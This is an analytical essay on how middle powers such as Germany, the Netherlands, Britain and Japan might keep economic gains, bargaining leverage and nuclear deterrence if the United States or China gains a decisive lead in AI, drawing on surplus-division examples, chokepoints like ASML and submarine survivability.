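Suppose a German machine-parts factory starts using an American AI system to design parts and plan production. Its output rises by €10 million a year after it has paid for the extra materials. Running the system costs the seller €1 million a year, so the two companies have €9 million to divide.

How they divide it depends on what the factory could use instead. In the table below, any alternative also costs €1 million a year to run and sells at cost.

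| The factory's best alternative | Most the American seller can charge | Seller's margin | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10m | €9m | €0 |
| A much weaker model, worth €2m a year | €9m | €8m | €1m |
| A slightly weaker model, worth €8m a year | €3m | €2m | €7m |
| An equally good model | €1m | €0 | €9m |

If a German factory can buy AI from only one seller and has no alternative, it becomes more productive, but Germany keeps almost none of the gain. If several sellers offer equally good models, the factory keeps nearly all of the gain, even if every seller is American. If one model is better than the others, its seller's margin equals the difference in value between that model and the next best one, which is the "frontier premium" measured in euros.

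The factory may not keep its gain, however. If its competitors buy the same AI, they will all cut their prices, and the gain will pass to the buyers of machine parts, many of whom are not German.

The result is worse for Germany if the AI replaces workers without adding output. Suppose it does the work of engineers who earned €10 million a year. If the AI costs €3 million a year, the factory's profit rises by €7 million, but Germany as a whole is €3 million worse off unless the engineers find other jobs that pay at least €3 million in total. If the AI costs €9 million, those new jobs would have to pay €9 million for the country to break even. The treasury would also have €10 million less in wages to tax and €1 million more in profit.

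### The optimistic argument

In a newsletter post about how middle powers could avoid being left behind, Forethought gives a reason to think that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep them economically relevant. The first premise is that AI companies will keep only a small part of the economic surplus from AI. The second, which extends Davidson's point about diffusion, is that most of the surplus will arise outside the United States, because most of the factories, workers and suppliers that AI needs are there. If both hold, much of the gain will go to people who are not American.

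The first premise fits the evidence so far. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while the main sellers' US revenue from it was about $7 billion. (Consumer surplus is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay.) *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, reports that the surplus grew from $116 billion in July 2025 to $172 billion in March 2026. The mean amount people wanted to give up chatbots for a month was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40, so the average is a little misleading.

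Businesses also seem to get much more value from AI than they pay for. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, values the working time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year. Users paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the newsletter Exponential View cited in DeLong, *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. That is a rate of $120 billion a year, or less than 5 percent of the value of the time saved. The model makers kept only about $5 billion of the $30 billion after paying for data centres. However, saved time adds nothing to income if workers finish early and do nothing else with it.

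Competition explains much of this. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while prices fell. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the frontier companies can charge. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models produce), against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Customers still paid about twenty times as much for Opus, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference in quality. Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in one quarter.

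The first premise describes a market with many sellers and small gaps between their models. It could fail if a few companies stopped competing on price, or if one company pulled far ahead, which an intelligence explosion would make more likely.

The second premise is probably true today, since about three-quarters of world output comes from outside the United States. But factories outside the United States are not necessarily locally owned, as Wossnig's simulation shows. The inputs may also lose their value. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* compares today's buyers of cheap AI to a town of weavers around 1820. Machine-made yarn helped weavers by making their main material cheaper, until the power loom began to replace them. German machine builders could likewise benefit greatly from AI that helps them design robots, until the robots, or factories in Texas, no longer need them.

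The conclusion also concerns "non-US actors" as a group, which includes China, the Gulf states and everyone else, so it could be true even if a particular country, such as Britain or Canada, did badly.

Middle powers can get some of the profit back by owning shares in the companies that sell AI, but this is a risky form of insurance. *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq index lost $8.7 trillion of market value between 6 October and 20 November 2026.

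### The permanent periphery

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment makes the pessimistic case in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He assumes that AI progress continues, that American frontier companies take most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate economic life. He asks what happens to the 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate.

Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes the AI companies, and the larger tax base will be in their country. A displaced worker in Osaka has no such claim and would depend on transfers that the United States chose to make. AI can also hurt countries that do not use it, because their competitors do. Leicht expects American companies and officials to favour American customers, since this reduces distillation and misuse and eases any shortage of computing power. He notes that by late May 2026 a handful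 of US firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

Leicht thinks a middle power is most likely to end up on the periphery through its own decisions. A government that fears dependence on foreign AI makes its companies buy domestic AI. The domestic AI is worse, so the companies that use it become less competitive, much as expensive energy has made some countries' industries uncompetitive. The government then has to protect those companies too, and so on through the economy. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and later reopened successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A protected middle power would be growing more slowly than the AI leaders, so reopening would hurt more every year.

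People on the periphery would not be poor by today's standards, and their incomes would keep rising. They could still sell some machines, suits and holidays, but those exports would buy a shrinking share of world output. Their governments would have little say in how the rest was used.

How much a delay costs depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose AI gradually raises the leader's annual growth rate over fifteen years as machines take over more tasks, including physical ones, and a follower goes through the same change some years later. The table shows how far the follower's income ends up below the leader's if they started with equal incomes.

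| Delay | AI adds 1 point to annual growth | AI adds 16 points to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2% | 3% |
| 2 years | 2% | 27% |
| 5 years | 5% | 55% |
| 10 years | 10% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the leader's growth rises from 2 percent a year to 18 percent. A follower ten years behind then has a fifth of the leader's income, even though it has adopted everything the leader has. Once both have finished the transition, that ratio stays fixed unless growth keeps accelerating, as in Davidson's superexponential case.

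A ten-year delay seems more plausible for a poor country than for Germany or Japan. Replacing a worker with a machine saves little where wages are low, and poor countries also have less capital, electricity and technical skill. Rich middle powers have high wages and plenty of factories, which give them good reasons to automate early. Restrictions on access or the protectionism that Leicht describes could still delay them. Even with explosive growth, the two-month lag that worries him would do little economic harm unless the firms with the head start used it to take markets that latecomers could not win back.

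### What economists have found about divergence

Recent economic research mostly predicts that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, with most middle powers on the richer side. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model to estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access in poorer countries would reduce the difference but probably not remove it.

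*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), also an IMF paper, finds that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. Emerging economies adopt it later and may be worse off at first because capital becomes more expensive for them. The paper describes this divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

This puts India in a different position from Japan or South Korea. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises an older warning by Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may undo development strategies built on cheap labour. India's outsourcing industry depends on foreign companies saving money by hiring Indians, and they will save less if software can do the job.

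Rich countries have more to lose from automation as well as more to gain. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) compared the jobs people do in 141 countries with the tasks that frontier AI can perform, and found that high-income countries are substantially more exposed. Exposure measures how much of the work AI could affect, not whether workers will become more productive or unemployed.

*Global Trade Linkages and the Cross-Country Distribution of the Gains from AI*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, is probably the most useful study for a middle power. Its OECD trade model covers 76 countries and 45 industries over the next decade. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of that range, and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. Cheaper imports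 from countries that use AI provide up to half of the gain in some countries that adopt AI more slowly.

Filippucci and colleagues then reran the model for each country, assuming that it alone did not adopt AI. The typical OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year. Its consumers still benefited from cheaper imports, but its producers lost customers at home and abroad. Britain was among the countries whose competitiveness suffered most. These results support Leicht's warning against opting out.

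It gives much less support to the idea of a permanent periphery. Even the difference between the top and bottom of the range, 0.85 points a year, would add up to only about 9 percent after ten years. But the model extrapolates from earlier technologies such as computers and the internet, so it does not cover the case where AI could replace most workers. The trade effects it examines also do not include a single AI seller raising its prices.

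The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the United States and China will not necessarily benefit most, because labour markets, public finances and social readiness matter as much as having the best models. The United States still ranks near the top in the OECD's numbers, partly because it adopts AI quickly and has large finance and technology industries.

### Caffarra's objection

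A country that would lose too much by opting out could buy the best AI and combine it with what it already does well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht has since proposed that American companies supply the models and Europe supply the factories, data and expertise, so that each side needs the other too much to cheat.

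The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would be a disaster for Europe. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she rejects even the term "middle power", because it casts Europe as a supplicant. She disputes the Europe 2031 scenario's suggestion that European industry has no future without frontier models. In her account, the value comes from what European companies know about machinery, engineering and biotechnology. AI can add to that value, but open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American frontier models, and many European companies already use them.

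Caffarra's second argument is about bargaining. To be useful in a factory, a model needs access to the factory's processes, trade secrets, contracts, prices and margins. Once a company has built its operations around one model and one cloud provider, it cannot easily switch. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to whichever side has the better alternatives, and that contracts almost never hold in the long run. European businesses were also supposed to share the gains from American app stores and search engines, but with two app stores and two million apps, the stores had the stronger bargaining position. She calls the new proposal "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory".

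The German factory shows how this could happen. With a slightly weaker model available, the American seller could charge at most €3 million a year. Suppose that after five years of integration, switching would cost the factory the equivalent of €4 million a year. The seller could now charge €7 million, and the factory's gain would drop from €7 million to €3 million, although neither model had changed.

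Leicht replies in *Import Imperatives* that nobody knows which uses will require the best AI, but the chance that some will is high enough that a responsible middle power should not give up access to it. In finance or cyber defence, for example, a good model may still lose to a better one. Caffarra's view of contracts also seems too sweeping, since companies routinely rely on long supply agreements. But a contract with an American company would not have kept Fable 5 running in Germany in June 2026.

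Caffarra and Leicht disagree most about how large the gap between the best and second-best models will be. If it stays small, Caffarra's approach costs European companies little and protects their bargaining position. If it becomes large, companies that refuse the best model will lose business to those that use it. Leicht's approach gives European companies access to that model, but they will still pay heavily for it.

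Being able to switch helps in both cases, so some proposals fall between the two. Brookings sees industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers. Because China is already strong in that field, Brookings recommends concentrating on uses where security, reliability and legal control matter more than price. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), a brief from a Brussels research centre, likewise recommends building on Europe's industrial strengths while still investing in every layer of AI.

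Germany has started building one of those layers. In February 2026 Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, which DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) describes as an effort to rely less on American computing providers. A factory that ran an open-weight model there could keep its data in Germany and would have an alternative if an American seller raised its price. If it ran only a closed American model there, the seller could still raise the price or withdraw the model.

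## Whether the leading state would still need its allies

If an American company withdrew its model from a German factory, Germany could respond effectively only if the United States needed something from Germany. America's allies now supply chip-making machines, air bases and many other things. A decisive lead in AI might make much of this unnecessary, and the allies would then have little to bargain with.

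### What other states supply

There are few published estimates of how long the US would need to replace its allies' contributions, so most of the times below are rough judgements. The data-centre figure is from Leicht, who told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build.

| What allies supply | Main holders | Time to replace | What advanced AI might change |
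|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | Ten years or more | Much faster design, but testing and manufacture still take time |
| Other chip tools and memory | Japan, South Korea | Several years | As above, and the US already has some makers |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan | Four to five years per plant | Faster construction and fault-finding |
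| Precision manufacturing and robotics | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Years for one product, decades for a whole industry | A great deal, once robots can build robots |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, Gulf states | 18 to 24 months per large site | Little at first |
| Minerals | Australia, Canada | Often ten years or more for a new mine | Better prospecting and substitute materials |
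| Markets | EU, Japan, Britain, India | No quick substitute | Foreign customers matter less if the US economy outgrows theirs |
| Military bases | Japan, Germany, South Korea, Britain | Nobody can copy a location | Long-range autonomous weapons might need fewer bases |
| Intelligence | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Years, for human sources and listening sites | Automated hacking and analysis could replace part of it |
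| Diplomatic support | All of them | The US cannot produce it at home | AI might help persuade governments, but they still have to agree |

The estimate for chip plants reflects recent experience. Taiwan's TSMC began making chips in volume at its first advanced plant in Arizona about four and a half years after announcing it.

For some of these inputs, allies mainly save the US time. The US has plenty of energy, for example, but AI companies need data centres sooner than they can build them at home. Leicht therefore suggests that a country offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years and ask in return for the same access to models that American customers get. The host would keep some leverage afterwards, because a data centre needs electricity every day.

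### What makes leverage last

A country that controls an input has lasting leverage over the leading state if the leading state uses the input continuously, cannot easily copy it or design around it, and would lose more than the controlling country if the supply were cut off.

A one-off sale of training data would not keep the leading state dependent on an ally. If an Indian outsourcing company sells an American AI company ten years of records showing how its accountants work, India has nothing left to withhold once the buyer has trained a model on them. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that such data could be strategically useful if the Indian government kept control of it and made access conditional on lasting partnerships.

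Ukraine has a better claim to lasting leverage from data. In March 2026 its defence minister offered allies millions of drone videos and other battlefield data for training AI. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents this offer as an example for other countries. Old videos lose value as the war changes, and Ukraine keeps producing new ones. But Ukraine also needs its allies' weapons, so it could hardly risk withholding its data.

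The Dutch lithography company ASML seems to have a much stronger position. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why these machines are hard to copy. Each machine's light source has more than 450,000 components and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines because much of the necessary skill comes from experience, and chipmakers need these engineers continuously, even when they are not buying new machines.

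### What ASML did for the Netherlands

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials to find out whether this monopoly gave the Dutch government any leverage in practice. From 2022 to 2024, the US pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older but still advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to China.

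The Dutch appear to have done quite well when the US restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China. In October 2022 the US restricted its own toolmakers before it asked allies to do the same, which an American official publicly called a "down payment". The Dutch did not introduce their own controls until June 2023, and they kept issuing licences after that. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, rose from 14 to 29 percent in one year.

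The interviews suggest a different explanation. The two governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the US found out how many machines ASML was shipping. From the beginning, the US could also have imposed its wishes through its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table". US officials held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with allies. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

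ASML depends on the United States almost as much as chipmakers depend on ASML. It makes EUV machines under an American licence, gets their light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, and does a lot of its research in Connecticut. Dylan concludes that a Dutch embargo would hurt the US but would also damage ASML's own business, and that the US could also retaliate through finance or security. So ASML meets the first two conditions for durable leverage but not the third.

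This is one negotiation, and the Netherlands never threatened an embargo. A Dutch government that had lost access to vital AI might accept much more harm than one defending sales to China. Some US officials also worried that if they used the rule too freely, foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. That gives allies some leverage, but it would matter only if they had years to use it.

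The Netherlands also faces pressure from China. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that aims to stop ASML from selling even its DUV machines to China. China might respond by withholding rare-earth metals. Farrell warns more generally that when many countries build up chokepoints to protect themselves, each country's chokepoints look threatening to the others, and they all end up less secure.

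Trying to use leverage may also weaken it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country might be able to threaten to cut off supplies only once before its customers find other suppliers. If an ally threatened to withhold something the US could replace in two years, the threat would mainly prompt the US to start replacing it.

### The case for mutual dependence

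In *The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay from February 2026, Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that middle powers suffer AI's harms whether or not they get its benefits, depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing for access, and have little influence over how the technology develops. They cannot stockpile AI against a cut-off, as they could oil or weapons, because every query needs a working data centre. Even a model in a local data centre would soon fall behind without updates from its developer.

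The essay describes three ways to secure access to the best AI models. Britain is allying closely with one leading state (bandwagoning), and risks deeper dependence if that state's goodwill fades. Malaysia is courting both the US and China (hedging), which works only while markets stay open. France says it wants sovereignty, but its efforts are too small to reach the frontier. Winter-Levy and Leicht favor none of the three, but advise countries to avoid any path that rules out importing the best models.

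Access alone would leave these countries as customers, so the essay also advises them to supply something the leading states cannot do without. They could make the inputs to AI, as ASML does, or turn its output into physical products, as German engineering companies and Japanese robot makers might. The essay also suggests work in which people value a human presence, such as health care and tourism. Such work would bring in income but little leverage, since no American president would change policy to keep Italy open to American tourists.

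Leicht had earlier explained why the US might want its allies to have powerful AI. He treats AI as a force multiplier that makes existing factories, laboratories and armies more effective, so the result depends on both the multiplier and how much there is to multiply. Suppose China has 30 units of industry, the US has 16, and Japan, Germany and South Korea together have 14, roughly in line with their shares of world manufacturing. On its own, the US would need AI that made its industry almost twice as productive as China's to match China's output. Together with the three allies, it could match China using AI no better than China's. The US would therefore have a selfish reason to put its best models in its allies' factories.

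By the same arithmetic, the US would not need its allies to win if its AI lead were large enough. If American AI made industry 20 times as productive as China's, the US alone would have the equivalent of 320 units against China's 30, before counting the 280 its allies could add. Leicht has in mind a close race, with the US barely ahead, and he doubts that an AI lead would quickly produce a decisive weapon.

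Allies might have more leverage if they pooled their assets. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj reports Judith Dada's proposal to combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chip tools, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each is a fragile source of leverage alone, but the US would find it much harder to replace all of them at once or to punish every holder. But it could offer one member a better deal for leaving. The Stanford FSI memo predicts that the US would respond to an independent technology bloc with bilateral deals of this kind.

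Allies could instead build a frontier model themselves. Leicht, whom Reed interviewed for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A group of rich democracies could afford it. But Leicht thinks they would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents. The US could refuse to supply either, so the allies would need leverage over the US even to start the project.

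### Whether a decisive lead would end the need for allies

Forethought raises the possibility that an America with superintelligence could dominate without continued support from its allies. Superintelligent AI would design substitutes for foreign machines, and robots would build them in the United States. American industry would grow until it had little need for foreign factories and markets, and new weapons would reduce the need for foreign bases. The US might still choose to treat its allies generously, though it would no longer need to.

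One objection is that physical work takes longer to speed up than thinking does. Suppose, for illustration, that the US would need 15 years to replace ASML at today's pace, with nine years for research and design and six for building, testing and training staff. If AI makes the research and design ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 years. Even infinitely fast research would leave six years, so to get below that the US would have to speed up the physical work too. If robots also doubled the pace of the physical work, the total would fall from 6.9 to 3.9 years.

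This gives allies time but does not protect them permanently. In Sytsma's RAND simulations, leaders with an intelligence explosion took a median of about ten years to become a hundred times as rich as followers. In this example, the Dutch monopoly would be gone well before then. The US also would not have to copy ASML's machine exactly. Canon has worked for years on stamping circuits onto chips instead of printing them with light. It has not solved the problem of stamps wearing out, but a very capable AI might.

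Another objection is that the US would still have to beat its rival, and a lead in AI research does not immediately produce ships, drones or ammunition. The Modern War Institute's *An Alliance-Enhanced Defense Industrial Base* argues that the United States cannot sustain a large war alone because it has too few factories, its supply lines are long and its adversaries have too many weapons stockpiled. If AI improves software and cyber operations before it improves factories, the US could be far ahead in AI and still need South Korean shipyards.

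The rivalry between the US and China could also end without a victory. In November 2026 their presidents met Russia's in Shenzhen but agreed nothing of significance. Gideon Rachman calls the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the US and China did settle their main disputes, each would need its allies less, even if neither had a decisive lead.

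A third objection is that seizing what allies have would cost far more than buying it. An army could occupy ASML's headquarters, but it would still need thousands of engineers to keep working and suppliers in several other countries. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons. This is a good argument that the US wouldn't invade its allies, but a weaker one that it wouldn't make them vassals, because it could threaten to withdraw AI, chips or military protection without occupying anything. And if AI could do the engineers' work, their refusal to work would matter much less.

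These objections make it likely that a leader with a decisive advantage would need some of its allies for several years after its AI research had moved well ahead, but they don't show that it would need them indefinitely. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil find chokepoints most valuable when progress is fast and the frontier premium is large. But fast progress would also make middle powers' chokepoints lose their value sooner.

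### During the race and after it

An asset can give an ally a lot of leverage during an AI race and very little afterwards. Suppose the US needs five years to replace a South Korean component, and China is only one year behind in AI. The US could lose its lead if South Korea cut off supply, so South Korea can ask for a lot in return for the component. If China has fallen permanently behind, the US can wait out the five years, or start replacing the component before any dispute begins.

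During the race, an ally that the US treats badly can move closer to China, or at least threaten to. After an American victory, China would have much less to offer that ally. The US might therefore have no material reason to keep a bargain that both sides would have kept during the race.

While the race is still on, the US may start preparing to do without its allies. Leicht told Reed that under his preferred arrangement, the US would still have more leverage than its allies and an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut them out. Each new American plant would make the US less vulnerable to China but also weaken the allies' bargaining position.

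Germany or Japan could lose the leverage their factories provide even without American competition. Once a factory runs on an American AI model, stopping production to put pressure on the US would hurt the factory's owners first, while the US could stop the factory by withdrawing the model. This is Caffarra's objection to industrial integration, applied to governments.

A Chinese lead would probably leave middle powers with even less to offer. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe Chinese capacity in manufacturing and robotics as vast, so China has less use for German or Japanese factories than the US does. China does need advanced lithography machines and foreign memory. But if it gained a decisive lead despite American export controls, it would probably have found substitutes for both. It might then want other countries mainly for their markets and political support.

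### How Washington has treated its allies

The US has its strongest reasons to treat allies well now, while the AI race is undecided. Its main initiative for working with them on AI is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the most important chokepoints, were not among the first seven.

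Winter-Levy and Leicht describe Pax Silica as an exchange of American technology for allied contributions to the chip supply chain, and see it as a step in the right direction. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values and strategic logic have failed to hold alliances together when national politics changed. He thinks mutual dependence would be more reliable, as long as allies keep producing something America wants.

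In the month Britain signed, the US reportedly suspended a separate technology agreement with it, the Tech Prosperity Deal, in a dispute over British food standards. Leicht had considered this deal perhaps the closest thing to the long-term, government-backed access that middle powers need. The reported suspension suggests that the US was willing to use AI as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute, even with an ally that had chosen to align closely with Washington.

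The administration's AI export programme is more encouraging, at least in intention. It promotes American chips, data centres and models abroad, which earns money for American companies and ties allies to their technology. The Stanford FSI memo says the government is unlikely to be able to carry out a complicated version of this plan, because its development and export-finance agencies are hard to use for the purpose. It also says that other countries often do not see the US as a credible long-term partner, so mutual leverage matters more than American assurances.

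American officials have also put domestic needs first when the best models were scarce. Leicht reports that when Anthropic told the government it planned to widen access to its Mythos model, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release.

The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then the US had barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost two weeks, including British, Japanese and South Korean users, whose governments were founding members. That same week, nearly three dozen countries also signed an American-backed declaration that, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), committed them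 to favour growth over strict AI regulation.

Governments kept signing agreements after the cut-off. In November, India, the US and eight other countries agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A country that cannot build frontier AI may still be better off with a partner that might withdraw access than with no partner.

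## Nuclear and military deterrence against a state with decisive AI advantage

Losing access to American AI models would hurt a middle power much less than losing a war. If AI gave it far better weapons than anyone else had, the leading state could add military threats to economic pressure. But nuclear weapons have so far let weak states defy much stronger ones. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. Sytsma's simulations counted even a hundredfold gap as extreme dominance.

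Britain and France could use nuclear deterrence to resist a state with a decisive AI lead, but only if enough of their weapons would survive an attack.

### What a disarming attack must achieve

Nuclear deterrence rests on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an attack. An attacker could try to remove this capability by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting them off from the people who give the orders, or shooting down the missiles. It could also combine these methods, using missile defences to intercept missiles that survived a first strike.

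Destroying the defender's nuclear weapons requires finding every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, and hitting them all within minutes. If the defender detects the attack early enough, it may launch its missiles before they are hit. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets.

A small failure rate is enough to ruin such an attack. Suppose a submarine escapes and launches 40 warheads, and missile defences have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, so there is an 87 percent chance at least one gets through. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, using the approximate number of warheads on a British or French submarine.

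| Warheads launched | 5% chance each gets through | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (one British submarine) | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 80 (one French submarine) | 98% | 55% | 8% |
| 120 (both) | 99.8% | 70% | 11% |

These figures assume that each warhead's chances are independent. That is a poor assumption while the warheads are still at sea, because all 40 are on the same submarine. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking it before it fires, the chance of retaliation is at most 5 percent. With three submarines hiding separately, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is only 14 percent. A small nuclear force therefore depends much more on hiding its submarines than on the number of warheads they carry.

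Experts also disagree about how much damage would deter an attacker. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining weapons would still be devastating. US policy has long given more weight to "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker that took this view might accept risks that the academics consider absurd.

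### The British and French arsenals

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the arsenals below as of January 2026. For comparison, the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and China about 620.

| State | Warheads | Main means of delivery | Longest missile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 290 | Submarines, aircraft | Over 9,000 km |
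| Britain | 225 | Submarines | Over 10,000 km |
| India | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a few on a submarine | Over 5,000 km |
| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft | 2,000 km |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines | 4,000 km |

Britain has four nuclear-armed submarines and always keeps at least one on patrol, with about 40 warheads. Only the prime minister can authorise their use. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, published by the UK government, describes the force as "fully operationally independent", which seems to be true of the decision to fire. Each submarine carries a "letter of last resort", which may contain orders to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, so an attacker could not rely on cutting communications with London to prevent retaliation.

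The equipment is much less independent. Britain builds its own submarines and designs its own warheads, although the current warhead is a modified version of an American design. But its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and it has bought the right to 58 of them. Britain is developing the outer shell of its next warhead in parallel with an American one. If the US ended this cooperation, British submarines could still sail with the missiles already on board, but Britain would probably struggle to maintain those missiles and eventually replace them.

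Britain's dependence on American missiles matters most if the US is the leading state, because Britain would then rely on the country it needed to deter. The US would also know the missiles in detail, having built them. If China were leading, the US would have good reason to keep supplying Britain.

France makes its own submarine missiles, so it doesn't rely on another state to supply them. About 240 of its warheads are for submarines and 50 for aircraft. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in the arsenal, which CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* describes as the first since 1992. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) reports that he also offered seven allies, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, a part in French nuclear exercises and temporary visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft. The offer may make an attacker less sure that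 France would stay out of a war over Germany, but it doesn't give Germany its own nuclear force.

Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their forces, possibly including their submarine patrols. If both countries kept submarines well hidden at the same time, an attacker would have to find at least two.

### Other nuclear states and American protection

India could deter an attack much more easily if the leading state were China rather than the United States, because its longest-range missiles can reach China but not the US mainland. India may have begun sending a submarine on occasional patrols with about 12 warheads, but the submarine's missiles have a range of only 700 kilometres. Pakistan and Israel show that fairly small states can build arsenals, but neither has a land-based missile that could reach the United States.

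Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons. They rely on *extended deterrence*, an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This helps against China and North Korea, but it offers no protection from the United States itself, and a future American government could withdraw the promise or demand something in return. If China gained the decisive lead and could disarm the US or stop most of its missiles, it would have much less reason to fear American retaliation on behalf of Japan or South Korea.

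Much of Europe is in a similar position. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the US keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at bases in Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Allied pilots would fly some of them in a war, but the US keeps custody of the bombs.

### Whether AI could find the submarines

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that hiding a submarine may become much harder by the mid-2030s. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres. Underwater drones could then follow it. AI would help design and operate all this equipment and combine its data with sonar recordings and intercepted communications. The radar satellites could also track Russian and Chinese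 mobile launchers.

However, seawater blocks most radar and light, and low-frequency sound is one of the few signals that travel far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Searching tens of millions of square miles of ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

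Many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require frontier AI. Lalwani suggests that states with mobile launchers could put netting over roads and build decoy vehicles. She also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset improvements in detection.

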